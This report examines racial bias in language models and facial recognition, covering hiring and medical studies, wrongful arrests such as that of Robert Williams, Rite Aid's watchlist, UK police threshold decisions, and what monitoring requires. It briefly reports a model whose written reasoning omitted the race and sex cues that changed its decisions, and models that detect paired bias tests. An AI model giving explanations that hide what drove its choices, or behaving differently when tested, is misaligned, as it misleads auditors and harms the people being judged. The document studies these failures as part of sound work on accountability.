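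Medicine also has formulas that treat race as a biological fact. For years, doctors used an equation that estimated higher kidney function for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same blood test result. Experts have since rejected the adjustment. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial models with questions about such ideas, and all four repeated some discredited claims.

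Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly a model applies the kidney adjustment:

1. Invent 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, races (Black or white) and levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood.
2. Ask the model to estimate each patient's kidney function.
3. Fit an equation to the answers, in which being Black multiplies the estimate by a number *m*.

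If the model ignores race, *m* is 1. In the rejected equation from 2009, it was 1.159. Han and colleagues found values of 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Suppose a Black patient's true result is 55. GPT-4's multiplier would raise it to 63. Doctors usually suspect chronic kidney disease when the result is below 60, so the patient might get treatment late.

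All three models are now several generations old, so these values may not apply to current models. A hospital could easily repeat the test before using a newer model. The effect in GPT-4 was large and consistent enough to detect with a few hundred invented patients.

### Harmless posts and chatbot answers

A moderation system wrongs a user when it flags a harmless post. To test one for racial bias, a tester needs posts that speakers of African American English (AAE) have judged harmless, along with standard English versions and equally casual versions without AAE grammar. Then, for each version:

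- false flag rate = harmless posts flagged ÷ all harmless posts

In Törnberg's dialect experiment, models labelled messages toxic 9.1 points more often in AAE than in standard English. That figure is the average gap between two versions of the same messages, not the share of harmless posts that a model wrongly flags. The three Gemini models also answered only 75% to 80% of the dialect questions, partly because they refused to judge people on negative traits, and the analysis left out the missing answers. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling AAE. The direction of the bias is fairly clear, but these studies don't show how many harmless posts a working platform removes.

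Chatbots may know a user's name because they store details from earlier conversations. Researchers at OpenAI put different names into ChatGPT's memory and compared how it answered the same requests. They reported that a name rarely led to an answer containing a harmful stereotype.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, and compared names with other cues to a user's race. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The correct answer never depended on race. On average, a Black name and a white name produced nearly the same answers. Writing in AAE or stating the user's race often produced a gap, but not always in the same direction. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made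 a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

OpenAI's reassuring result for names therefore doesn't show how a chatbot treats Black users in general. Unlike OpenAI, which compared full answers, Tonneau and colleagues allowed only "yes", "no" or a number, so their study can't detect differences in tone or detail.

### Instructions and hidden names

The easiest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. All four worked with plain prompts but were unreliable when the prompt included company details. The gap between Black and white applicants varied with the model, the company and the instruction, and reached 15 points.

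Reading the model's explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Removing names from résumés still leaves other cues to an applicant's race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. A résumé may also reveal race through a language, a professional society or the way the applicant writes. In Törnberg's experiment, dialect affected hiring judgements far more than names did.

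Deleting names can also make a biased system pass an audit. If the software removes the name before the model reads the résumé, a name-swap test will find no gap, even if the model treats applicants differently based on their college or dialect. The auditor would have to vary those cues instead.

### Retraining and editing the model

Developers can also train the model further. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. Successful retraining might produce this pattern, but OpenAI changed much else between those models, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any particular training.

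Training can also overcorrect. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and the difference was significant for 12 of them. An employer who used such a model would discriminate against white applicants and still penalise people who write in AAE. Retraining on dialect has had mixed results so far, with the small Llama model improving on some traits and getting worse on others.

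A more direct approach changes how the model represents race internally. As a language model reads, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, and some combination of those numbers tracks the race that a name suggests. Karvonen and Marks edited it as follows:

1. Give the model invented cases that differ in the person's race, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After rescaling, the difference gives a line, with Black names towards one end and white names towards the other.
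3. While the model reads a real résumé, move every word to the midpoint of that line:

- edited numbers = original numbers − (position on the line − midpoint) × direction of the line

Suppose Black names average 3 on this line and white names average −1, so the midpoint is 1. A word at 2.5 moves back by 1.5, and a word at −2 moves forward by 3. Both end up at 1, so the model can no longer use this line to tell them apart.

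In four open models, this usually reduced the racial gap in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the models' preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had found the line using different cases. That suggests the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

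Of the four repairs, this one worked best in these tests, but few employers could use it. Editing requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model don't have. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed about half the bias from two small models but worked poorly when the prompts changed. Their own tests covered only Black and white applicants and did not include dialect. AAE may affect a model partly through ideas about education or class, which moving every word to the midpoint between Black and white names would not necessarily remove.

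## How a false match becomes a wrongful arrest

A false match harms someone when police act on it. Before they do, several people should have a chance to notice the mistake: the analyst who reviews the candidate list, the detective who follows up the lead, the witness who looks at a line-up and the judge who signs a warrant. Police forces often answer criticism of biased software by pointing to these checks. None of these checks stopped the error in the case of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit.

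### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's camera recorded the theft, but the video was grainy and poorly lit and never showed the thief's face clearly, according to Michigan Public's *Farmington Hills man sues Detroit police after being wrongly IDed* (2021). A minimum standard for probe images could have ended the matter there. Instead, Detroit police sent a blurred still to the Michigan State Police for a search, as the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, represented Williams.)

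The state police ran the search in March 2019, and it returned the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. The next safeguard was human review. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, had said that an analyst examined every image the software matched, Fox 2 Detroit reports. Whether or not anyone checked Williams's photograph, the match reached the detectives.

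The detectives should then have looked for other evidence. A complaint on Williams's behalf, quoted by Michigan Public (2020), says they appear to have done nothing with the match for about four months. They never asked where he was during the theft. He was driving home from work outside Detroit, according to the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) says the detectives also gathered no witness statements or fingerprints.

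In July 2019, police showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's old licence photo, to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola. She had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video as the police. She picked Williams, and police obtained an arrest warrant. A judge depends on what police put in the warrant request, and a line-up identification sounds like eyewitness evidence unless police explain in the request who made it.

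Police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*. They held him for 30 hours. In his account, published by the ACLU of South Dakota, officers took his mugshot and a DNA sample, and then nobody spoke to him for 18 hours. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the county prosecutor later dropped the case and apologised, and that the city's attorney said there had been police misconduct.

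### Why the checks did not add up

The police department said that it never makes arrests based solely on face recognition. According to Good Morning America, it said the investigator had also reviewed the video, interviewed witnesses and held a line-up. Williams's lawyers dispute the claim about witnesses. Even on the department's account, the line-up added almost no evidence, because the software and the contractor both compared Williams's photograph with the same poor video, and a chance resemblance could mislead both. Evidence other than a face, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or an alibi, would have been a better check.

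A line-up is a weak check on a face search even when the witness saw the crime. Suppose the culprit is not among the six photographs and the witness always picks somebody. If all six look equally like the culprit, the witness will pick the suspect one time in six. But the software selected the suspect because he looks like the culprit, while police chose the other five to fit a rough description. If the witness picks the suspect half the time as a result, the line-up will appear to confirm three times as many false matches as a fair one. A larger database makes this worse because it is more likely to contain a very close lookalike.

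Detroit has since agreed not to hold line-ups based solely on a face recognition lead, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

### What other cases add

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard that he did not commit, and took two years to clear his name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the probe image as a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Unlike the contractor in Detroit, the guard who identified Gatlin had been at the scene. But police steered him towards Gatlin's photograph, and later admitted that doing so was improper. An eyewitness is therefore no protection against a false match if officers already believe the match and reveal this to the witness.

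Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit, which the ACLU filed in June 2026 and which is summarised in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, alleges that police left several facts out of the warrant request. They allegedly didn't mention that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town, or that a search of number plate records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant. If the allegations are true, the judge never saw evidence police had that should have stopped the arrest.

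According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the match was the key evidence police used against Dillon's alibi. Police should have used the alibi to test the match. The "93 percent match" mentioned in news accounts is a similarity score, not the probability that the software had found the right man. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidates as grounds for arrest when they were only leads.

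A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in a state she had never visited. Officers arrested her while she was babysitting four children. The charges were dropped, but she had been unable to pay her bills from jail and had lost her home, and she is suing police in Fargo, North Dakota. She is white, and her case shows that the same failures of investigation can also harm people from groups with low false positive rates, although such cases should be rarer.

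### Counting the known cases

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States differ. When Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024, Metro Times counted at least six people who had reported being wrongfully arrested. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026, and CBS News reported over a dozen that June.

New cases explain part of the increase, but the counting rules matter too. Compilers may disagree about whether to include people whom police detained but never charged, or cases in which police deny that the match prompted the arrest. Press reports are also an unreliable basis for a list. CBS News calls Dillon "Richard" and dates his arrest to 2023, so a careless compiler could count him twice.

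The Federation says the nine cases "mostly" involved Black people, without giving a number. If the white grandmother is one of the nine, between five and eight of the others were Black, or 56% to 89% of the total. That is far above the Black share of the US population, but it does not measure the software's bias, because the expected share depends on the population used for comparison. Detroit's three known cases all involved Black people. About 78% of the city's residents are Black, so three residents picked at random would all be Black about 47% of the time. But Williams lived outside the city, and about 14% of Michigan's population is Black. Three people picked at random from the whole state would all be Black about 0.3% of the time.

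So whether the three cases look damning depends on which of the two baselines is used. A better baseline would be the racial makeup of the people Detroit police searched for, because a search for a Black suspect mostly returns Black lookalikes. The cases also may not be independent. In a brief, the ACLU (2024) cites court papers from *Oliver v. Bussa*, a second Detroit lawsuit against the detective whom Williams sued. If one investigator's habits lead to more than one wrongful arrest, those arrests are weaker evidence about the software.

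The known cases are good evidence of how the safeguards fail, but no one can calculate an error rate from them. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation, but no one knows how many were mistakes. A wrongful arrest usually becomes public only if the person learns that police used the software, proves their innocence and finds an interested lawyer or reporter. Someone with no alibi may plead guilty to a lesser charge and never be counted.

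### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

The Federation quotes a commentator who thinks that a simple rule requiring extra confirmation of each match "would probably do the trick". Such a rule could help, but reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images as the software. A search without a match threshold returns dozens of wrong faces, and reviewers must be rejecting nearly all of them, or wrongful arrests would be far more common. The faces they fail to reject are likely to be those that look most like the suspect.

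Facial recognition software picks out people who look like the suspect, so a reviewer is more likely to accept its false matches than to mistake a random stranger for the suspect. Suppose the software produces a false match in five of every 100 searches, and the reviewer accepts half of them. Then 2.5 false matches per 100 searches will get past the reviewer. That is five times the 0.5 that would get through if the false matches were random strangers and the reviewer mistook one in ten of them for the suspect.

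In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, which the ACLU cites in its brief, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to decide whether the person in a photograph appeared in a candidate list produced by software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants were wrong more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. The photographs were of passport quality, so a reviewer working from a shop camera frame would probably do worse.

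People also find faces of other races harder to recognise, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Meissner and Brigham (2001) combined three decades of experiments in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*. Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race. Most of these experiments tested memory, so they apply more directly to an eyewitness at a line-up than to an analyst comparing two pictures side by side.

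If the effect carries over to analysts, human review could reduce false matches for everyone and still widen the racial gap. Say the software returns one false match per 1,000 searches for white people and five for Black people, and a white reviewer accepts 20% of the false matches to white faces and 30% of those to Black faces. The numbers that get through are 0.2 and 1.5, so the ratio between the groups rises from 5 to 7.5. (These rates are invented, and a Black reviewer might narrow the gap.)

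The software's answer can also influence the reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the two faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, whether the judgment was attributed to a computer or a person. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but a "same" label made them more willing to call any pair a match, so telling reviewers to look harder would not solve the problem. A police force could instead hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and include lists that it knows contain no match, to see how often reviewers pick somebody anyway.

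Written rules do not guarantee a proper check either, even when noticing the error takes no skill at comparing faces. New York's police have a specialist unit that can reject poor probe images, and their policy treats a match only as a lead. They still wrongly arrested Trevis Williams, whom a victim picked out of a line-up although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. In Detroit, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the Federation says the video showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

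It is harder to say how common such lapses are. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation for the claim that officers "routinely" arrest the top match without investigating first. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for a ban on police use of the technology, and "routinely" may be too strong for the number of known cases.

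### What the UK inspectors found

In Britain, an operator verifies a match from a retrospective search and sends it to the investigating officer, according to POST. The officer may have had no training in face recognition.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence suggests where to look, whereas evidence can help to justify an arrest or prove a charge. Some investigators also made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action", which could mean anything from an unnecessary visit to an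 arrest. A minister had told Parliament in March that the inspectors would look at whether there had been wrongful arrests (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, as the National Physical Laboratory had found with the Cognitec software. People from ethnic minorities are therefore most at risk when an officer treats a match as proof.

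Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face recognition vendor's summary of the report. The 74% is weak evidence of accuracy because it includes searches that returned only wrong matches. If the software finds 99% of the people who are in the database, and 74% of the people police searched for were in it, there were about 2,000 such searches. If half were in it, there were about 71,000. To tell these cases apart, police would have to record whether each match turned out to be right.

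### Biased software and unequal use

Even software with equal error rates can harm one racial group more than another if police use it unequally. For a police force that scans people in the street, the risk to an innocent person has two parts:

- risk of a false match = chance of being scanned × chance that a scan returns a false match

Only the second part measures the bias of the software.

South Wales Police officers can photograph a person with a smartphone and search for the face in custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) describes internal police figures for 2025, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which cover scans of 257 adults and 14 children. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the area's population, so they were about 4.2 times as likely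 as white people to be scanned.

Part of this gap matches the pattern of arrests, since 11% of the people arrested in the area were from ethnic minorities. Minorities are 1.6 times as likely to be arrested, which leaves a factor of 2.6 in the 4.2-fold gap that arrests do not explain. If officers had scanned people in proportion to arrests, about 30 of the 271 people scanned would have been from ethnic minorities, but about 65 were. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

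The figures still do not prove that officers chose people by race. Cardiff is more diverse than the rest of the force's area, so the fair comparison figure would be higher than 7% if most scans took place there. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the system roughly once a fortnight to identify a dead person. A better test would look only at scans of suspects and compare them with the other people officers stopped in the same places. Arrests are also an imperfect benchmark, because they too depend on officers' choices. The force accepts that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" but says the number of searches is small and the technology is new to it.

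Where cameras are placed also affects how often people are scanned. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters, mainly in areas that were disproportionately non-white. Staff followed, searched or expelled customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators also found higher false positive rates in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities, so these customers faced more scans and more errors per scan.

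The Metropolitan Police tested fixed live facial recognition cameras in the London borough of Croydon. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes Croydon as one of the areas where the force uses the technology most. At the 2021 census, about 23% of Croydon's residents were Black, compared with 13.5% of all Londoners. The police credit the cameras with helping to make 173 arrests in six months, and report that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. A real benefit to residents would be a reason to accept more scanning, but the same people would still bear the risk of a false alert.

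In retrospective searches, unequal risk comes from who is in the database. Police were led to Williams by his driving licence photograph, so he could have been in the database without ever having been arrested. By contrast, an innocent person in the UK's Police National Database is usually there because police once arrested them. If police arrest one group at twice the rate of another, its innocent members are roughly twice as likely to be in the database and therefore exposed to a false match.

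Many of the custody photographs in the police database should not be there. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people in it were never charged with a crime. An official review put the number of unlawfully held images in the hundreds of thousands, but Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, thought there were "probably several million". Computer Weekly puts the total number of custody photographs at more than 19 million. If three million were held unlawfully, they would make up about one in six of the photographs that a search could return. In 2026, inspectors found that forces were still holding images they should have deleted.

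Better software would make any one search less likely to point to the wrong person, but it would not fix the unequal scanning in South Wales or remove the unlawfully kept photographs. Likewise, if South Wales officers scanned every group at the same rate but the software returned false matches five times as often for one group, people in that group would still face five times the risk of a false match.

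## Why harms go unseen after a system is in use

Biased software can harm people for years before anyone outside the organisation using it finds out. Sometimes nobody has measured its errors, or those who did told hardly anyone. Even when the error rates are public, people who are arrested or turned down for a job may not know that software played a part.

### Rite Aid and the errors nobody counted

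Rite Aid had face recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies from October 2012 to July 2020, according to NCJA's *FTC Rite Aid barred from using facial recognition after profiling likely shoplifters*. The most detailed account is FTC (2023), a court complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. No court tested the complaint's allegations, because Rite Aid settled, but much of the evidence comes from the company's own records.

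Cameras in Rite Aid stores photographed shoppers as they came in, and software compared the photos with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. If a similarity score passed the match threshold, an employee received a phone alert with both photographs and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. By July 2020 most watchlist entries also had no name, so employees couldn't check a shopper's identity against them.

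Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company ran a pilot in a few shops but did not measure the false positive rate. When it changed suppliers, it again asked for no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed media and customer reaction as the only risk.

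The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second did, and company policy required employees to use it, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. With that much missing, the share of alerts that were false could lie almost anywhere between two limits:

- lowest possible share = alerts marked as bad matches ÷ all alerts
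- highest possible share = (alerts marked as bad matches + alerts with no outcome) ÷ all alerts

For example, suppose employees received 900 alerts, recorded outcomes for 300 and marked 100 of those as bad matches. The true share of bad matches could be anywhere from 11% to 78%, a range wide enough to hide a very large racial gap.

Regulators therefore had to infer the errors from the locations of the alerts. In those eight months, the system sent over 5,000 alerts to shops more than 100 miles from the one that had put the person on the watchlist. One photograph set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country. Another, which employees in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and although every recorded outcome was a bad match,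 the photograph stayed on the list.

The evidence about race is also indirect. The FTC inferred from similarity scores that shops in mainly Black and Asian communities had a higher false positive rate. According to the complaint, alerts in those shops were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. A higher error rate is therefore likely, but Rite Aid did not keep the records needed to calculate it.

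The figures on location are firmer. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as a shop in an area where white people were the largest group.

Rite Aid employees accused shoppers of theft in front of their families or colleagues, and turned some away without their medicines. The mother of the 11-year-old girl they searched told the company she had missed work because her daughter was so distressed. Employees also called the police on a Black woman because the software had matched her to a photograph they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid investigated that incident but did not change its policies. Several customers told the company they suspected racial profiling,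 so it had warnings even without statistics.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the data and any algorithms built with it, and the order requires notice to customers and independent assessments, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement.

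### The Police National Database and the errors nobody announced

In Britain, officials measured the bias in the software that searches police custody photographs, but the public waited about 20 months for the results. The main dates come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) and from a minister's answer published on Parallel Parliament. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report the decisions about the match threshold, which they found in documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

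| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The database gained a face search |
| 2021 | A new algorithm replaced the original one |
| 2022 | Home Office tests found more false positives for women than men, and uneven results across racial groups |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office and police commissioned independent tests |
| March 2024 | The Home Office received draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned of the bias, and their council raised the threshold |
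| October 2024 | The council reversed the change; ministers first learned of the bias |
| April 2025 | The Home Office received the final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learned of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office published the report |

At around 25,000 searches a month, police made about 350,000 between the reversal and publication.

The police lowered the threshold because the higher one had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The loss mattered because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The Home Office argues that false matches do little damage because officers check each candidate before acting. As of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database.

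Police lost leads when the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, but those figures don't show how many of the leads were good. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 fewer returned anybody. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven true matches in every 100. If real searches behaved the same way, at most about 70 of the 420 lost leads included the right person. But real probe images are often worse than those in the test, and true matches from poor images score lower, so police may have lost many more good leads. The comparison is also rough because the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Police could have measured the loss by running a sample of searches at both thresholds and checking whether the extra candidates were correct.

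The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none happened. To report one, a police force would have to accept that it had arrested the wrong person and trace the mistake to the facial recognition search. In March 2026 Lord Alton, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the Home Secretary how the department tracked such arrests and how many there had been. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned, but not arrested, because of a false match.

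Even if the police were right to lower the threshold, that did not justify keeping the test results from the public. They could have published the error rates and defended their choice openly. Because they did not, a lawyer whose Black client became a suspect through such a search could not cite the results to question the match.

The secrecy also kept the bias from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. In August 2025 the ICO published its first audit of police face recognition, covering two Welsh forces that used both retrospective and live searches (ICO, 2025). By then the Home Office had the final report on the national database, but the ICO did not hear of the bias until late November. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing"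 given their regular contact.

Some of the elected officials who oversee police forces were blunter. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, said that if the bias had harmed nobody, this was "more by luck than design", and complained that people who knew about the bias had not told the affected communities.

The Home Office's summary of the results was also selective. It stated that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, but it gave no false positive rate and did not name the groups with more false matches. It listed the new algorithm and the reissued guidance as responses to the findings, without mentioning that police had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Readers had to find the error rates in the full report and the history of the threshold in the press.

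The Home Office chose the replacement, from Idemia, in a competition that compared bidders' algorithms partly on the department's own tests. It promised operational testing in early 2026. In February 2026 a minister told Lord Alton's committee that forces would pilot the software. Lord Alton took this to mean that police elsewhere were still using the old algorithm. He also asked whether police would have to use the new software at the settings where tests found no significant bias. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors were still reporting bias against ethnic minorities that November, which suggests that the old algorithm remained in use for at least part of the year. It is unclear whether Idemia's algorithm has since replaced it.

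### What one person can see

Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says the Metropolitan Police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras wrongly identified him. He knew what had gone wrong and brought a legal case. Someone arrested after a retrospective search may have much less information on which to base a challenge.

An officer may take the rule that a match is only intelligence as a reason to leave the match out of the case file, which hides the search. The file might then record only that a witness picked the suspect from a line-up. The defence lawyer would have no reason to ask how clear the probe image was, who else was on the candidate list, or how often the software makes mistakes about people of the defendant's race. Rite Aid did not tell its shoppers about the cameras either, and it instructed employees not to reveal them.

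A person who learns that a facial recognition search misidentified them sees only one error, which could come from a biased system or from one that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Suppose half of a police force's searches are for Black people and half are for white people. If the software treated both groups equally, five false matches in a row would all involve Black people about 3% of the time, so five such cases would be reasonable evidence of bias. One case can't show bias on its own. The five people may live in different towns and have different lawyers, so their cases may never be compared.

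A rejected job applicant has a similar problem. To show that their name made the difference, they would need to know what happened to an otherwise identical application under another name, and such an application exists only in an experiment. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model approved roughly 40% of the Black applicants it had rejected when they were given a white name. For white applicants, the equivalent figure was a little over 20%. Some of these reversals may be random variation in the model's answers. Even with effects this large, no individual applicant could have told whether their name had lost them an interview.

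### Why language models are harder to watch

A false match in face recognition can usually be proved wrong, for instance by an alibi or a fingerprint. An employer has no comparable way to find out that it wrongly rejected a job applicant, because the applicant never does the job. The employer sees only how the people it hired turned out. It can compare rejection rates between groups, but a difference may come from the applicants' qualifications, and equal rates can hide both qualified applicants who were rejected and unqualified ones who were hired.

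It is also difficult to reconstruct the system that made a decision. A developer can replace the model behind a product without telling the customer, and an employer can change the prompt in a minute. Karvonen and Marks found that just adding details about the company to the prompt could create a racial gap. If an applicant complains six months later, any test of the system might therefore involve a different model with different instructions.

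Bias against a dialect can also go unseen, because an employer may ask applicants for their race on a form but is unlikely to record which of them write in African American English (AAE). If a model marks down AAE and favours Black names, as many did in Törnberg's experiments, the two effects could cancel out in the employer's totals by race, even though Black applicants who write in AAE would still be at a disadvantage.

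Harms are hardest to detect in private conversations. A person who asks a chatbot what salary to request sees only one number, and has no reason to suspect that someone with a different name or way of writing would have received a higher one. The developer may have records of both conversations but not know either user's race or how their negotiations turned out.

### What monitoring needs

To find errors after release, an organisation has to keep a record of each use of the system. For a police search, the record should include:

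- the date, the reason for the search, the software version and the match threshold
- the probe image, with a note of its quality, and the candidate list with its scores
- what the reviewer decided and what officers did next
- whether the match proved right, proved wrong or remains unresolved
- the race, sex and age of the person searched for, where known, and of anybody falsely matched.

The equivalent for a language model is the full prompt, the exact model version, the answer and the final human decision. These logs contain sensitive data, so the organisation needs to restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them. Without racial labels, the organisation cannot check for a racial gap. Bot Mutiny reports that South Wales Police could produce counts by ethnicity for its smartphone scans, but the public learned of them only through a freedom of information request. The force is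 now reviewing its approach.

The next step is to count errors by group, with unresolved cases in a separate column so that nobody mistakes them for successes. A small organisation may never record enough errors to reveal a gap. Suppose police make equal numbers of searches for two groups, and false matches occur in 0.5% of searches for one and 2% for the other. A force would need about 20 false matches, or 1,600 searches, for an 80% chance of detecting that fourfold gap. At 500 searches a year, that would take more than three years, while all UK forces together make 1,600 searches in about two days. If officers recorded outcomes for only a third of searches, as Rite Aid's employees did with alerts, the force would need about 4,800 searches. It therefore makes sense to pool the counts nationally and insist on complete records.

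Every software update needs a new test, ideally before anyone uses the new version. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the 2021 update to the Police National Database returned seven times as many correct matches. The same tests found the uneven false positives, which the match figure alone would not have revealed, but police had already been using the software since the previous year. A tester should run the same images through the old and new versions, compare the results for each group, and set the threshold again.

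An employer using a language model can do much the same by keeping a fixed set of paired applications that differ only in name or dialect, and running them through the model whenever it or the prompt changes. The employer still needs the logs, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that models can often detect that such pairs are a test.

People also need to be told when software has affected a decision about them, early enough to challenge it. In a criminal case, the warrant request and the case file should mention any facial recognition search and include the probe image and the candidate list. Telling a defendant about a past search gives away little, though police may worry that publicity helps offenders avoid cameras. Notice can also improve the statistics, because people who know about a search can report errors that officers missed or did not record.

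An incident database collects reports from many organisations, which makes it easier to notice when unconnected people have complained about the same product. Like the lists of known wrongful arrests, it cannot be used to calculate an error rate, so it is mainly useful for helping testers decide where to look.

### What the Information Commissioner found

The regulator's audits show that police forces were far from this kind of monitoring. In August 2026, after auditing five forces in England and Wales, the ICO published 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, lists the areas that needed work, including senior oversight, staff training, and records of what personal information forces used, where it came from and who received it. Forces also needed to check that their systems were accurate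 and to reduce the risk of bias.

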